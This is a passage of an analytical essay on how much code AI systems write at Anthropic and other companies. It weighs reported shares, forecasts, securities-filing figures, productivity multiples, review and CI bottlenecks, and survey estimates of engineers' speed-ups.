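A few other technology companies have also published shares. Snap, which makes Snapchat, reported in 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. Companies with low shares have less reason to announce them, so the published figures probably overstate how much code AI generates across the industry. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach developers whose employers have published nothing.

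Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers, and put the share at 42% for 2025. That figure is an average over only 979 of them, all AI users. If the other 170 had used no AI at all, including them would have lowered the average to about 36%. A JetBrains survey put the share at 47%, similar to Sonar's 42%.

Counts based on records of developers' work can come out lower. GitClear's estimate of about a quarter of commits covers only measurable AI assistance, so it may miss an answer that someone copied from a chatbot into a file.

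Researchers can also train a program to distinguish AI-written code from human code, then run it on public repositories, where many programmers share their work. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but the program can misclassify code. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written code, the estimated AI share would be 5% in a repository that contained no AI code. Edited AI code is hard to recognise, and newer models may write code that differs from the training examples. Public repositories also exclude most of the code that companies write for themselves.

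EconoTimes concludes that no one has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The available figures still give some indication of which differences come from adoption and which come from definitions.

The long rise in Google's reported share must largely reflect adoption. The share has grown almost thirtyfold since 2022, and no known difference in counting comes close to explaining that. Including or excluding pasted text changed the March 2025 result by a factor of about two and a half. The apparent fall from 50% to about 25% in 2024 almost certainly reflects a difference in definition. The later rise from 50% to 75% probably includes a good deal of real adoption, but nobody outside Google can say how much without a published method.

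Most of the gap between Sonar's 42% and Google's 75% comes from comparing 2025 with the following year. Sonar's figure is an average for 2025, when Google's reported share rose from somewhat above 30% to about half. Google's engineers may still have been further ahead than others that year, because Sonar's figure includes code that AI only assisted with and leaves out people who didn't use AI.

Adoption also varied within Google, even though its engineers had good access to AI tools and to models trained on the company's internal code. In one study of about 54,000 Google developers, 36,000 began using Transform Code, one of the company's main AI tools, during 2024, while 18,000 had not adopted it by December. A single percentage for the company therefore combines people who used AI all day with people who had not adopted this tool.

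## The shares reported by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reports a higher share of AI-written code than Google or Microsoft, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted such shares well before the company reached them. In a March 2025 interview, he said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," according to the transcript that Redwood Research quotes. He said more cautiously that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and how to design it.

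Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered or how to count it. Anthropic says Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits before it launched Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Applied to Anthropic, the forecast meant a rise from a few percent to 90% in about half a year.

### What happened at the deadline

The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. That month, he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He suggested that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

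He had a point about jobs. He argued on another occasion that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each of them can get more done. But his forecast was about code, and 70% would have fallen well short of it. At 70%, people and other tools write 30 of every 100 lines, three times as many as at 90%.

In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, omits that qualification.

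AI's share of the code on many teams can be very different from its share across the whole company. If AI wrote 90% of the code on a third of the teams and 30% on the others, and all the teams produced the same amount, AI would have written 50% of the company's code.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated about the same figure for AI's share of merged lines at Anthropic that month, after reading Amodei's statements and talking privately with Anthropic employees. He believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. An Anthropic employee had told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt considered plainly false.

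Greenblatt also scored the forecast as a probability. He took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, which might imply a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and he estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome a little over twice the probability Amodei did. The score is rough because Greenblatt had to reconstruct both sets of probabilities afterwards.

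Greenblatt revised his guess to 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, which meant Anthropic would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's measured share of merged lines was above 80% in May 2026, and its figure for September was above 90%. If both figures cover the same kind of code, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company up to a year late, and Greenblatt's range may also have been slightly early. Even so, going from a few percent to about half in eight months would be very fast, and Amodei was right to expect a steep rise.

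Greenblatt called it charitable to apply the forecast to Anthropic alone. The forecast is much less accurate if it covers everyone's code. When The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast after six months, Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but stronger evidence supports the same conclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a study in *Science* of Python functions (small units of a program) on GitHub. AI had written about 29% of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from other countries. Studies take time to publish, so the share was probably higher by the time the study appeared in January 2026, though it is unlikely to have reached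 90%.

AI's share may have come close to 90% for some kinds of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI startup Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with. His definition is broad because it includes first drafts, which a programmer may mostly rewrite.

In January 2026 Amodei made a broader forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Software engineering includes working out what to build and checking that it works, so AI could write all the code without the forecast being true.

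### Engineers who no longer type code

The highest figures come from individual engineers. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that by June Cherny had gone eight months without writing a line of code by hand.

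Cherny's claim about himself is unusually easy to interpret because, if someone types no code, it hardly matters whether one counts lines, characters or pull requests, or whether scripts are included. Most disputes about counting concern code that a person and an AI both worked on.

Cherny's claim about his colleagues is harder to accept. He said "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company was AI-generated, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. The figure for Claude Code itself was about 90%, and it would be odd if the company as a whole had a higher share than the team that makes the tool. The 90% might include older code from before the team relied on Claude so heavily, in which case the share of its new code could have been higher. More likely, Cherny was describing how most people around him worked and rounding up.

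At OpenAI, a researcher who posts under the pseudonym Roon made much the same claim about himself. Asked what percentage of his coding AI did, he answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore." He was describing only his own work, so his answer can't serve as a figure for OpenAI. Because he is a researcher, his 100% may also include many scripts that Anthropic's share of merged lines would leave out. OpenAI has warned against reading much into the volume of code.

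A few engineers like Cherny can greatly raise a company's share. Suppose one engineer has agents write everything and merges 1,000 lines a day, while nine colleagues each merge 100 lines a day and type half of them. AI has written 1,450 of the 1,900 lines, or 76%. That would fall within the spokesperson's range, although nine of the ten engineers still type half their code. Averaging the engineers' individual shares would instead give 55%.

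Unlike most programmers, Anthropic's staff also have their own product to test when they use Claude. Greenblatt suggested that this might raise the share without saving much time, because people may hand work to Claude partly to learn what it can do. But Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. If so, they have less reason to pad their code than engineers whose managers set targets for it, as some managers at Meta have.

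### Anthropic's figures side by side

TechSpot reported that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, put the share at "90%-plus" on a podcast in the spring of 2026. The table lists the company's main figures by date, with Redwood Research's estimate for comparison.

| Date | Who gave the figure | AI-written share | Code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back | Low single digits | Merged code |
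| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | The company's code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | The company's code |
| Spring 2026 | Krishna Rao | "90%-plus" | The company's code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production |
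| June 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | Includes scripts and experimental code |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's securities filing | More than 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

The three Anthropic figures that clearly cover merged code rise steadily, from a few percent to about 50% and then to more than 80%. Most of that increase must reflect a change in how people at Anthropic work, because no plausible counting error would turn a few percent into 80%. The table also includes figures that don't clearly cover merged code, which can make Anthropic's share seem to rise and fall repeatedly.

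The earliest figure may still be somewhat too low. Before they had coding agents, programmers at Anthropic often copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. If the company identifies Claude's work mainly from its agents' records, it would miss much of this older code, and some of the reported growth since then would come from Claude's work becoming easier to trace.

Amodei's range was probably too high in September 2025. The spokesperson gave the same range four months later, but the share probably rose over the autumn, since Anthropic's coding agents were improving quickly. Greenblatt's estimate for October is also below the bottom of Amodei's range, and Greenblatt thought that Amodei had only a vague sense of the number.

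gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026) gives the same range, 70% to 90%, for a looser measure, the proportion of code that Anthropic's teams write "with Claude Code assistance". This can include lines that a person typed. The range may also describe differences between teams, with some near 70% and others near 90%, rather than uncertainty about the company's average.

Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* describes a feature for customers that matches records of Claude Code sessions with commits and pull requests on GitHub. The feature counts code as assisted only where there is "high confidence" that Claude Code was involved, which reduces false matches but can also leave out real ones. Anthropic may not have used this feature for its own figure of more than 80%.

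### Why 80% and 90% can both be right

Anthropic published both the figure of more than 80% and the figure of 90% or more in *When AI builds itself*, so the difference between them can't be due to a change over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the higher figure in its headline and the measured 80% in its text.

The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code. Suppose Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and all of the scripts. Its overall share would reach 90% if Anthropic's staff produced as many lines of scripts as merged code, since Claude would have written 180 of every 200 lines. That much throwaway code is plausible at a company that constantly runs experiments.

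In a footnote to the essay, Anthropic calls its measurement conservative because the tracing system misses some of Claude's work and the total includes auto-generated code. The remaining 20% therefore includes some code that people didn't write by hand.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system credits Claude with 80 of 100 merged lines. Of the other 20, build tools generated eight, Claude wrote four that the system missed, and engineers typed eight. Claude therefore wrote 84 lines. Excluding the build tools' output leaves 92 lines, so Claude's share is 91%, which is above 90% even with no scripts counted.

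Anthropic's essay doesn't give the sizes of these corrections, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the true share was nearer 82% or 92%. This also makes it unclear whether Amodei's forecast was correct. With the larger corrections, the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged lines could have reached 90% by May 2026, within Greenblatt's range.

Some errors could also make the measured share too high. If Claude moves a file that a person wrote, or re-indents it, a simple tracing system might count the whole file as Claude's. An engineer may also dictate a change so precisely that Claude does little more than type it. The footnote covers only errors that lower the share, and the essay does not describe the tracing in enough detail to rule out errors that raise it.

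### What the securities filing adds

Anthropic's latest figure comes from its registration statement, which a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2.

Press reports gave the 90% figure before the amendment. One appeared the day after the first filing under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude") (Ducellier, 2026). The amendment, as Europa Press quotes it in Spanish, refers to contributions to the company's code. That is a different body of code, because it includes much besides Claude, such as Anthropic's websites and internal tools.

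A false number is riskier for a company in a registration statement than on a podcast. American law allows people who bought shares in an offering to sue if the registration statement was false on a point that matters to investors, and an honest mistake is no defense for the company. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable if they failed to investigate properly. Anthropic had 22 such banks (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to ask where the 90% came from.

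But no regulator has confirmed it. According to the cover of the first filing, the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, and the information in it may change. Rijo notes that even the financial statements for the latest quarter were unaudited.

An audit of the accounts wouldn't have settled the question, because no rules define what counts as an AI-written share. Investors can compare companies' revenue because accounting rules define it, but Anthropic could truthfully report different AI-written percentages for the same month.

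In the passage that Europa Press quotes, Anthropic doesn't define a contribution. The next sentence is about the volume of code that engineers contribute to the codebase, which suggests that Anthropic meant code that people had kept and shared, measured by length. If so, the figure is comparable with the one for May, and the share that Anthropic did not credit to Claude fell from just under 20% to less than 10% in four months.

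If "contributions" includes scripts and experiments, though, the September figure matches what Anthropic's leaders had already estimated in June, and the share may not have risen. There is some reason to suspect that the counting changed, because Anthropic's figure for code per engineer rose over the same period from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times, a large jump for a single quarter.

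When Greenblatt questioned Amodei's remarks in October 2025, he asked Anthropic to publish its share in a more authoritative place and explain exactly what it measured. He suggested a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, because he trusted precise claims there more than offhand ones. Anthropic has since done both, but in separate documents. *When AI builds itself* defines the measure more clearly, while the filing exposes the company to more legal risk if the number is wrong. The older figure of more than 80% is more useful for comparison with other companies, because readers know that it covers lines merged to production and is probably an underestimate.

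The filing also gives Anthropic a motive to report a high share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it.

But Anthropic also describes the automation of its work as a danger. In the amendment, it warns that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Europa Press reports that the warning is based on internal estimates and on what the company expects of future models, rather than current ones, so the 90% share doesn't prove that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

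METR examined non-public evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable business concern, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate.

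Even a perfectly measured share of code written by Claude wouldn't show that Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code by hand. Suppose the average engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. If that engineer still typed as much as the average engineer contributed in 2024, the typed code would be only about 2% of their current total. Claude could have written almost all of the rest without reducing the amount the engineer typed.

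## Whether more code means more work done

From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day barely changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic's securities filing, the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic doesn't claim that the work done grew as much as the code, and it calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

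### Eight times and 45 times

Anthropic marks two points where the flat line turned upward: in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting pieces for an engineer to paste, and in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who examined what the eightfold figure implies, puts the increase at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and then eight times. A rise from eight to 45 in the next quarter is far steeper than the one before it.

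Both multiples are daily figures per person with a 2024 baseline, but they may count different things. The June essay counts merged lines, while the filing, as Europa Press quotes it, refers to the "volume" of code contributed and doesn't define the unit. The essay's chart divides by active contributors, meaning anyone who wrote a change in the previous twelve months, and the filing divides by engineers. If lawyers and salespeople now contribute code, counting their code but leaving them out of the headcount would raise the multiple.

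An average can also hide an uneven spread. The filing gives an average, while the essay describes a "typical engineer", which may or may not mean the same thing. If nine engineers in ten merged eight times the 2024 level of code and the tenth merged about 380 times that level, the average would be about 45 times the 2024 level, but the typical engineer would have merged only eight times that level.

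A separate count suggests that much of the jump is real. In an engineering post that October, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day "as of September". The September figure may describe the busiest days. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reports that the company's chart shows about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

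The same chart shows roughly three to five times as many merges in the third quarter as in the second. That growth would raise the eight to between 24 and 40, before allowing for new staff. Reaching the filing's 45 would then take somewhat longer changes or a somewhat different way of counting, but not a completely new definition.

The eightfold figure also supports Anthropic's caveat that its engineers didn't type every line not credited to Claude. If those lines made up 20% of the total in the second quarter, they alone came to 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers who say they have mostly stopped typing code are very unlikely to be typing 60% more of it than in 2024.

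### How volume can outrun value

Line counts can rise without more work being done if the same task takes more lines. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten participants completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa reports that their finished pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. He takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold.

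Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code by the time volume reached 2.5 times the baseline, and in his experience the next models were not much wordier. The later growth from 2.5 to eight times the baseline must therefore have come mostly from something else. But he adds that the padding could grow if agents work so fast that nobody has time to read and trim their code.

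Tests add lines too. An agent can quickly write 200 lines of tests for a 50-line function, and all 250 lines count when they merge. Good tests are useful, particularly if another agent will soon change the function, but the fifth test of the same behaviour is worth much less than the first.

Engineers can merge more changes without writing more code by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At Anthropic, though, changes seem to have become larger at first. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as they adopted Claude Code. Lines of code per person had grown by 150% in the quarter that had just ended. If the two figures share a baseline, the average pull request had become about 50% longer. Merge counts are harder to interpret after June, because Anthropic was then replacing pull requests with "change requests" in a new review system,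 and the two units may differ in size.

Counts of merged lines include churn, which is code that someone replaces or deletes soon after it merges. If an agent adds 500 lines on Monday and replaces all of them on Thursday, the engineer has merged 1,000 lines, but only 500 remain in the codebase. Some churn is useful, since a quick first version can show what the second should look like. None of Anthropic's published multiples excludes churn.

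Engineers can also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such code still has some value. If AI makes a job 25 times faster, the job is worth doing if each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% as much as an hour of the engineer's main work. A codebase could therefore fill up with software worth as little as 4% as much as the code people used to write.

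Redwood Research made a similar point in October 2025. A reader objected that the quality of merged code at Anthropic would then have had to fall a long way, and that developers at good companies remain responsible for what they submit. This is a good reason to doubt that the extra code is sloppy, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is unimportant, because a clean, well-tested tool that three people use once will pass review.

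### From lines to uplift

Discounts like these leave open how much more an engineer gets done. Kwa estimates it with a standard model from economics, in which a researcher produces results by combining code with everything else the job involves, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Suppose coding took a fraction *β* of the researcher's time before AI, code output has since grown by a factor *M*, and the other work has not become any faster. In the simplest version, the researcher's uplift is

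*U* = *M*^*β*

If half of work time goes to coding and the amount of code rises eightfold, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

It also assumes that code and other work substitute for each other to a moderate degree. Kwa found that the uplift hardly changes even if extra code is nearly useless without extra thinking, because the speed-up needed to explain the eightfold growth in code changes too. If code substitutes poorly for other work, researchers would move their time elsewhere, so they could only have produced eight times the code if each hour of coding had become about 23 times as productive. If it substitutes well, they would spend most of the day coding, and an hourly speed-up of less than five would be enough. The uplift is nearly three in both cases.

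The two effects cancel only when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight. Kwa published his analysis before the filing. Using 45 in the same equations gives a much wider range.

| How well code substitutes for other work | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.83 | 6.7 |
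| Well (elasticity 2) | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The newer, more dramatic figure is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than the older one. The top row would also require each hour of coding to have become about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. Either code substitutes for other work better than that row assumes, or a line merged in September 2026 was worth much less than one merged in 2024.

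One result from the model counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck reading, in which researchers can use extra code only in fixed proportion to their other work. If coding had taken half their time, even infinitely fast coding would at most double the amount of code they could use. Their output of code could not then grow eightfold, provided that people write code because it helps their research.

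That proviso is one of the weaker parts of the argument. Kwa acknowledges that people may write more code because using an agent is fun or because their employer encourages it. When he assumed that AI speeds up careful, high-stakes code much less than routine code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting that version for wordiness lowered it to about two. His overall estimate for coding agents at Anthropic is around 2.5, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. An uplift of that size would greatly change a researcher's work, but it is less than a third of the growth in lines of code.

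Researchers can study telemetry, the records that tools keep automatically, instead of counting lines of code. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) takes each person's agent sessions for a day, estimates how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and divides that by the estimated time they took with it. Padding in the code doesn't directly affect this ratio, but unimportant tasks can still inflate it. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a person ten hours, the ratio is 60, even if nobody would have spent ten hours building it.

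People also increasingly use agents to start other agents, and in the logs the instructions one agent gives another can look like messages a person typed. Confusing the two would affect the result, because the person's time is one of the two quantities in the calculation. METR checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors.

### Gains that don't depend on counting lines

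The best evidence that more code can mean more work done is work whose results someone can observe without looking at the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service through which other companies' software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. Padding the code could not have reduced the number of errors.

The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make the fixes. That is about one fix per working day, which is believable for slow work in unfamiliar code. But Anthropic also gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they didn't save anyone four years of work. They made the service more reliable, but the value of that depends on how common the errors had been, and the essay doesn't give that figure.

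In a larger example, a team of seven at Anthropic built a new version-control system and moved the company off Git, the industry's standard tool, within five months. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Scion*, calls this a four-year project and a well-documented case of serious engineering with agents. The system is a much harder test than a prototype because it has to work for everyone at once and any lost or corrupted code would be obvious. The four-year figure is still an estimate, since nobody tried to build the system without agents.

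The project also complicates the case for acceleration. Anthropic needed a new system because its engineers and agents were merging more code than the old one could handle. Some of the agents' code therefore goes into handling the extra code they produce, and all of it counts towards the volume per engineer.

Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The increase therefore can't be explained by productive people adopting the tools first. But the study can't fully separate the effect of the tools from other changes in the same months, such as a more urgent project. Wilmers and colleagues also found more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. Signed contracts are harder to inflate than lines of code, though demand for Claude was growing quickly and would have raised sales anyway.

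### Defects and maintenance

Writing eight times as much code would be of little benefit if most of it soon needed repair. Anthropic's main evidence that Claude's code works is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly finished the user's task without needing correction. This method can track a trend across thousands of sessions, but it can't detect faults that appear weeks later.

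Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can understand the code and build on it. Many of its employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly on par with it by mid-2026. The essay notes that they don't all agree, but a highlighted sentence beside the text states parity as a fact. Most of the code was also only a few months old, and engineers usually discover that code is hard to maintain when they return to it a year or two later.

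Even if Claude's code has the same number of bugs per line as human code, eight times as much code will contain eight times as many bugs. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes this pattern at a company outside the AI industry. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, set out to double its engineers' productivity in a year. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion.

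That is a fairly good result, since the risk of each change seems to have stayed about the same while AI took over most of the writing. But a service's customers are affected by the total number of incidents rather than the number per change. If a company merges two and a half times as many changes, each one must be 60% less likely to cause an incident for the total to stay the same.

AI wrote at least 82.6% of Honeycomb's new code by June 2026, about the same share as at Anthropic in May. Honeycomb's merges had grown about two and a half times, while Anthropic's lines of code per engineer had grown eight times. Part of that gap comes from the difference in units, but two companies can evidently report similar AI-written shares after very different changes in volume.

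Anthropic's response to the extra risk is its automated Claude reviewer. When the company tested it on old code, it flagged roughly one in three of the bugs that had led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for using Claude. Anthropic's own engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer improves quality, but not enough to offset an eightfold increase in the volume of code. If the number of serious bugs per line stayed the same and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many would still get through as before. Testing on known bugs also doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms, each of which takes someone's time. And where Claude also wrote the code, the reviewer may miss the same bugs the author did.

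### Where the load moved

Human code review was a bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, because an engineer who directs several agents can submit far more code in a day than a colleague can read carefully. The company could let people read less closely, let the automated reviewer decide more, or accept a backlog of unreviewed code. The first two options would keep the reported volume of code rising and leave more of the checking to machines.

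Testing came under strain as well. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the software and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. To avoid waste, the company uses a service that selects and runs only the tests a change could affect. Engineers patched that service three times before they found a lasting solution.

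The load on CI seems to have grown faster than the number of merged changes, which rose about twelvefold between May and the busiest days of September, although the periods don't match exactly. One would expect this from agents, because an agent may run the tests after every attempt, including those it later throws away, while a person usually tests a change when it is nearly finished.

Version control then became the biggest constraint. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that CI alone copies the codebase about 25 million times a day. On a day with 30,000 merged changes, that is more than 800 copies per change. The codebase is more than 25 gigabytes compressed, so the company could not have kept making full copies for long. In its October post, Anthropic wrote that coding was no longer the bottleneck and that source control, builds and CI now were.

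The strain extends beyond Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Programmers were very unlikely to be producing fourteen times as much useful software, but GitHub's machines have to store and process every commit, whether or not it is useful.

More machines and better engineering can relieve most of these limits, and agents can help build the fixes, as they did with version control. Human attention is harder to expand. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work". They monitor their agents instead of reading all the output, and they build tools that show what the agents are doing.

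## What engineers say about their own speed

Counts of code can't show how much more an engineer gets done with AI, so companies also ask their staff. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50%. In March 2026, the median estimate from its research staff was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. These are direct estimates of AI's effect on output, but the respondents couldn't observe how much they would have done without it.

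### Time saved and output gained

The percentage gain from AI depends on whether it measures time saved or extra output. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours by hand and five with AI. She saves 50% of her time, and if she fills the spare hours with similar tasks, her output rises by 100%. A 50% rise in output is a much smaller gain, because each task still takes six hours and 40 minutes, a third less time than by hand. If AI cuts the time for every task by a fraction *t*, output in the same working hours is 1 / (1 − *t*) times as large.

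An engineer who halves the time she spends on a task might therefore report a "50% boost", and a reader who takes this to mean 50% more output would credit her with only half the real gain. An engineer who produces 50% more in the same time but says he saves half his time overstates the gain, since he saves only a third.

High estimates also depend heavily on guesswork. An engineer who finishes a job in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. A guess of eight hours puts her speedup at four times and a guess of ten puts it at five, and few people could say which guess is better for a job they never did by hand.

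Engineers who have just received a better model may also report the speed-up on the one task that used to fill their afternoons. Their work as a whole has sped up much less, because the gain on one task doesn't shorten the others (Amdahl's law).

### Anthropic's August 2025 study

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and were 50% more productive with it. They put these figures at 28% and 20% for a year earlier. Fourteen percent said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

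Taken at face value, these answers suggest that most of the year's gain came from using Claude for more kinds of work. If the 59% refers to working time, people were using Claude for twice as much of the day as a year earlier. On that assumption, an hour with Claude produced about 1.8 times as much as an hour without it, up only slightly from 1.7 the year before.

Anthropic also asked people how Claude had changed the time they spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. For almost every kind of task, they reported a slight drop in time and a larger rise in output. An engineer might spend nearly as long on debugging as before but fix many more bugs.

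The answers about time varied a lot. Some people said they spent considerably longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work harder to understand code they hadn't written. Others said they now kept going with problems they would once have abandoned, which takes longer but may be worth it. Anthropic couldn't tell how people used the time they saved.

Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of those units would be work she would not otherwise have done. Her gain on the work she would have done anyway would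 be about 26%, not 50%. The extra work can still be valuable, and one researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to test different approaches to a problem.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean with no checking, and others with only a light check. Either way, they used Claude for far more work than they were willing to hand over. AI can therefore write a large share of a company's code while engineers are still involved in almost every change.

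In the interviews, people said they gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design and strategy for themselves. One didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, because explaining the background would take too long. Several worried that they would lose the coding skills they needed to catch Claude's mistakes. If that happens, they may still report that they get more done even as they become worse at supervising Claude.

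Session records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that between February and August 2025 the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the average task difficulty, which Anthropic rated from 1 to 5, rose from 3.2 to 3.8. This is good evidence that people were trusting Claude with longer and harder tasks. It doesn't show how much more they got done, because Anthropic's sample shows the mix of work but not the total.

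Anthropic says the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day "roughly corroborates" the survey's 50% figure. The two figures are similar but come from different groups, since the survey included researchers, whose main product isn't pull requests.

The way Anthropic found its respondents could also have raised the estimates. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in several internal chat channels, and another 64 by messaging 207 people in 20 teams (a 31% response rate). Enthusiasts and people with strong complaints were probably more likely to reply than people with no particular opinion. The survey wasn't anonymous, so some employees may have hesitated to tell their employer that its main product was of little use to them. The interviewers spoke to the first 53 people who responded, which may have favoured the keenest.

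Anthropic acknowledges these problems and METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated their own gains from AI. It replies that the conditions in which METR's developers did badly, such as large codebases they already knew well, match the tasks its own staff say they don't give to Claude. This may explain why Anthropic's engineers gained more, but it does less to support their estimates, because someone who chooses tasks for an AI well can still misjudge how much time it saved.

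### The fourfold estimate of March 2026

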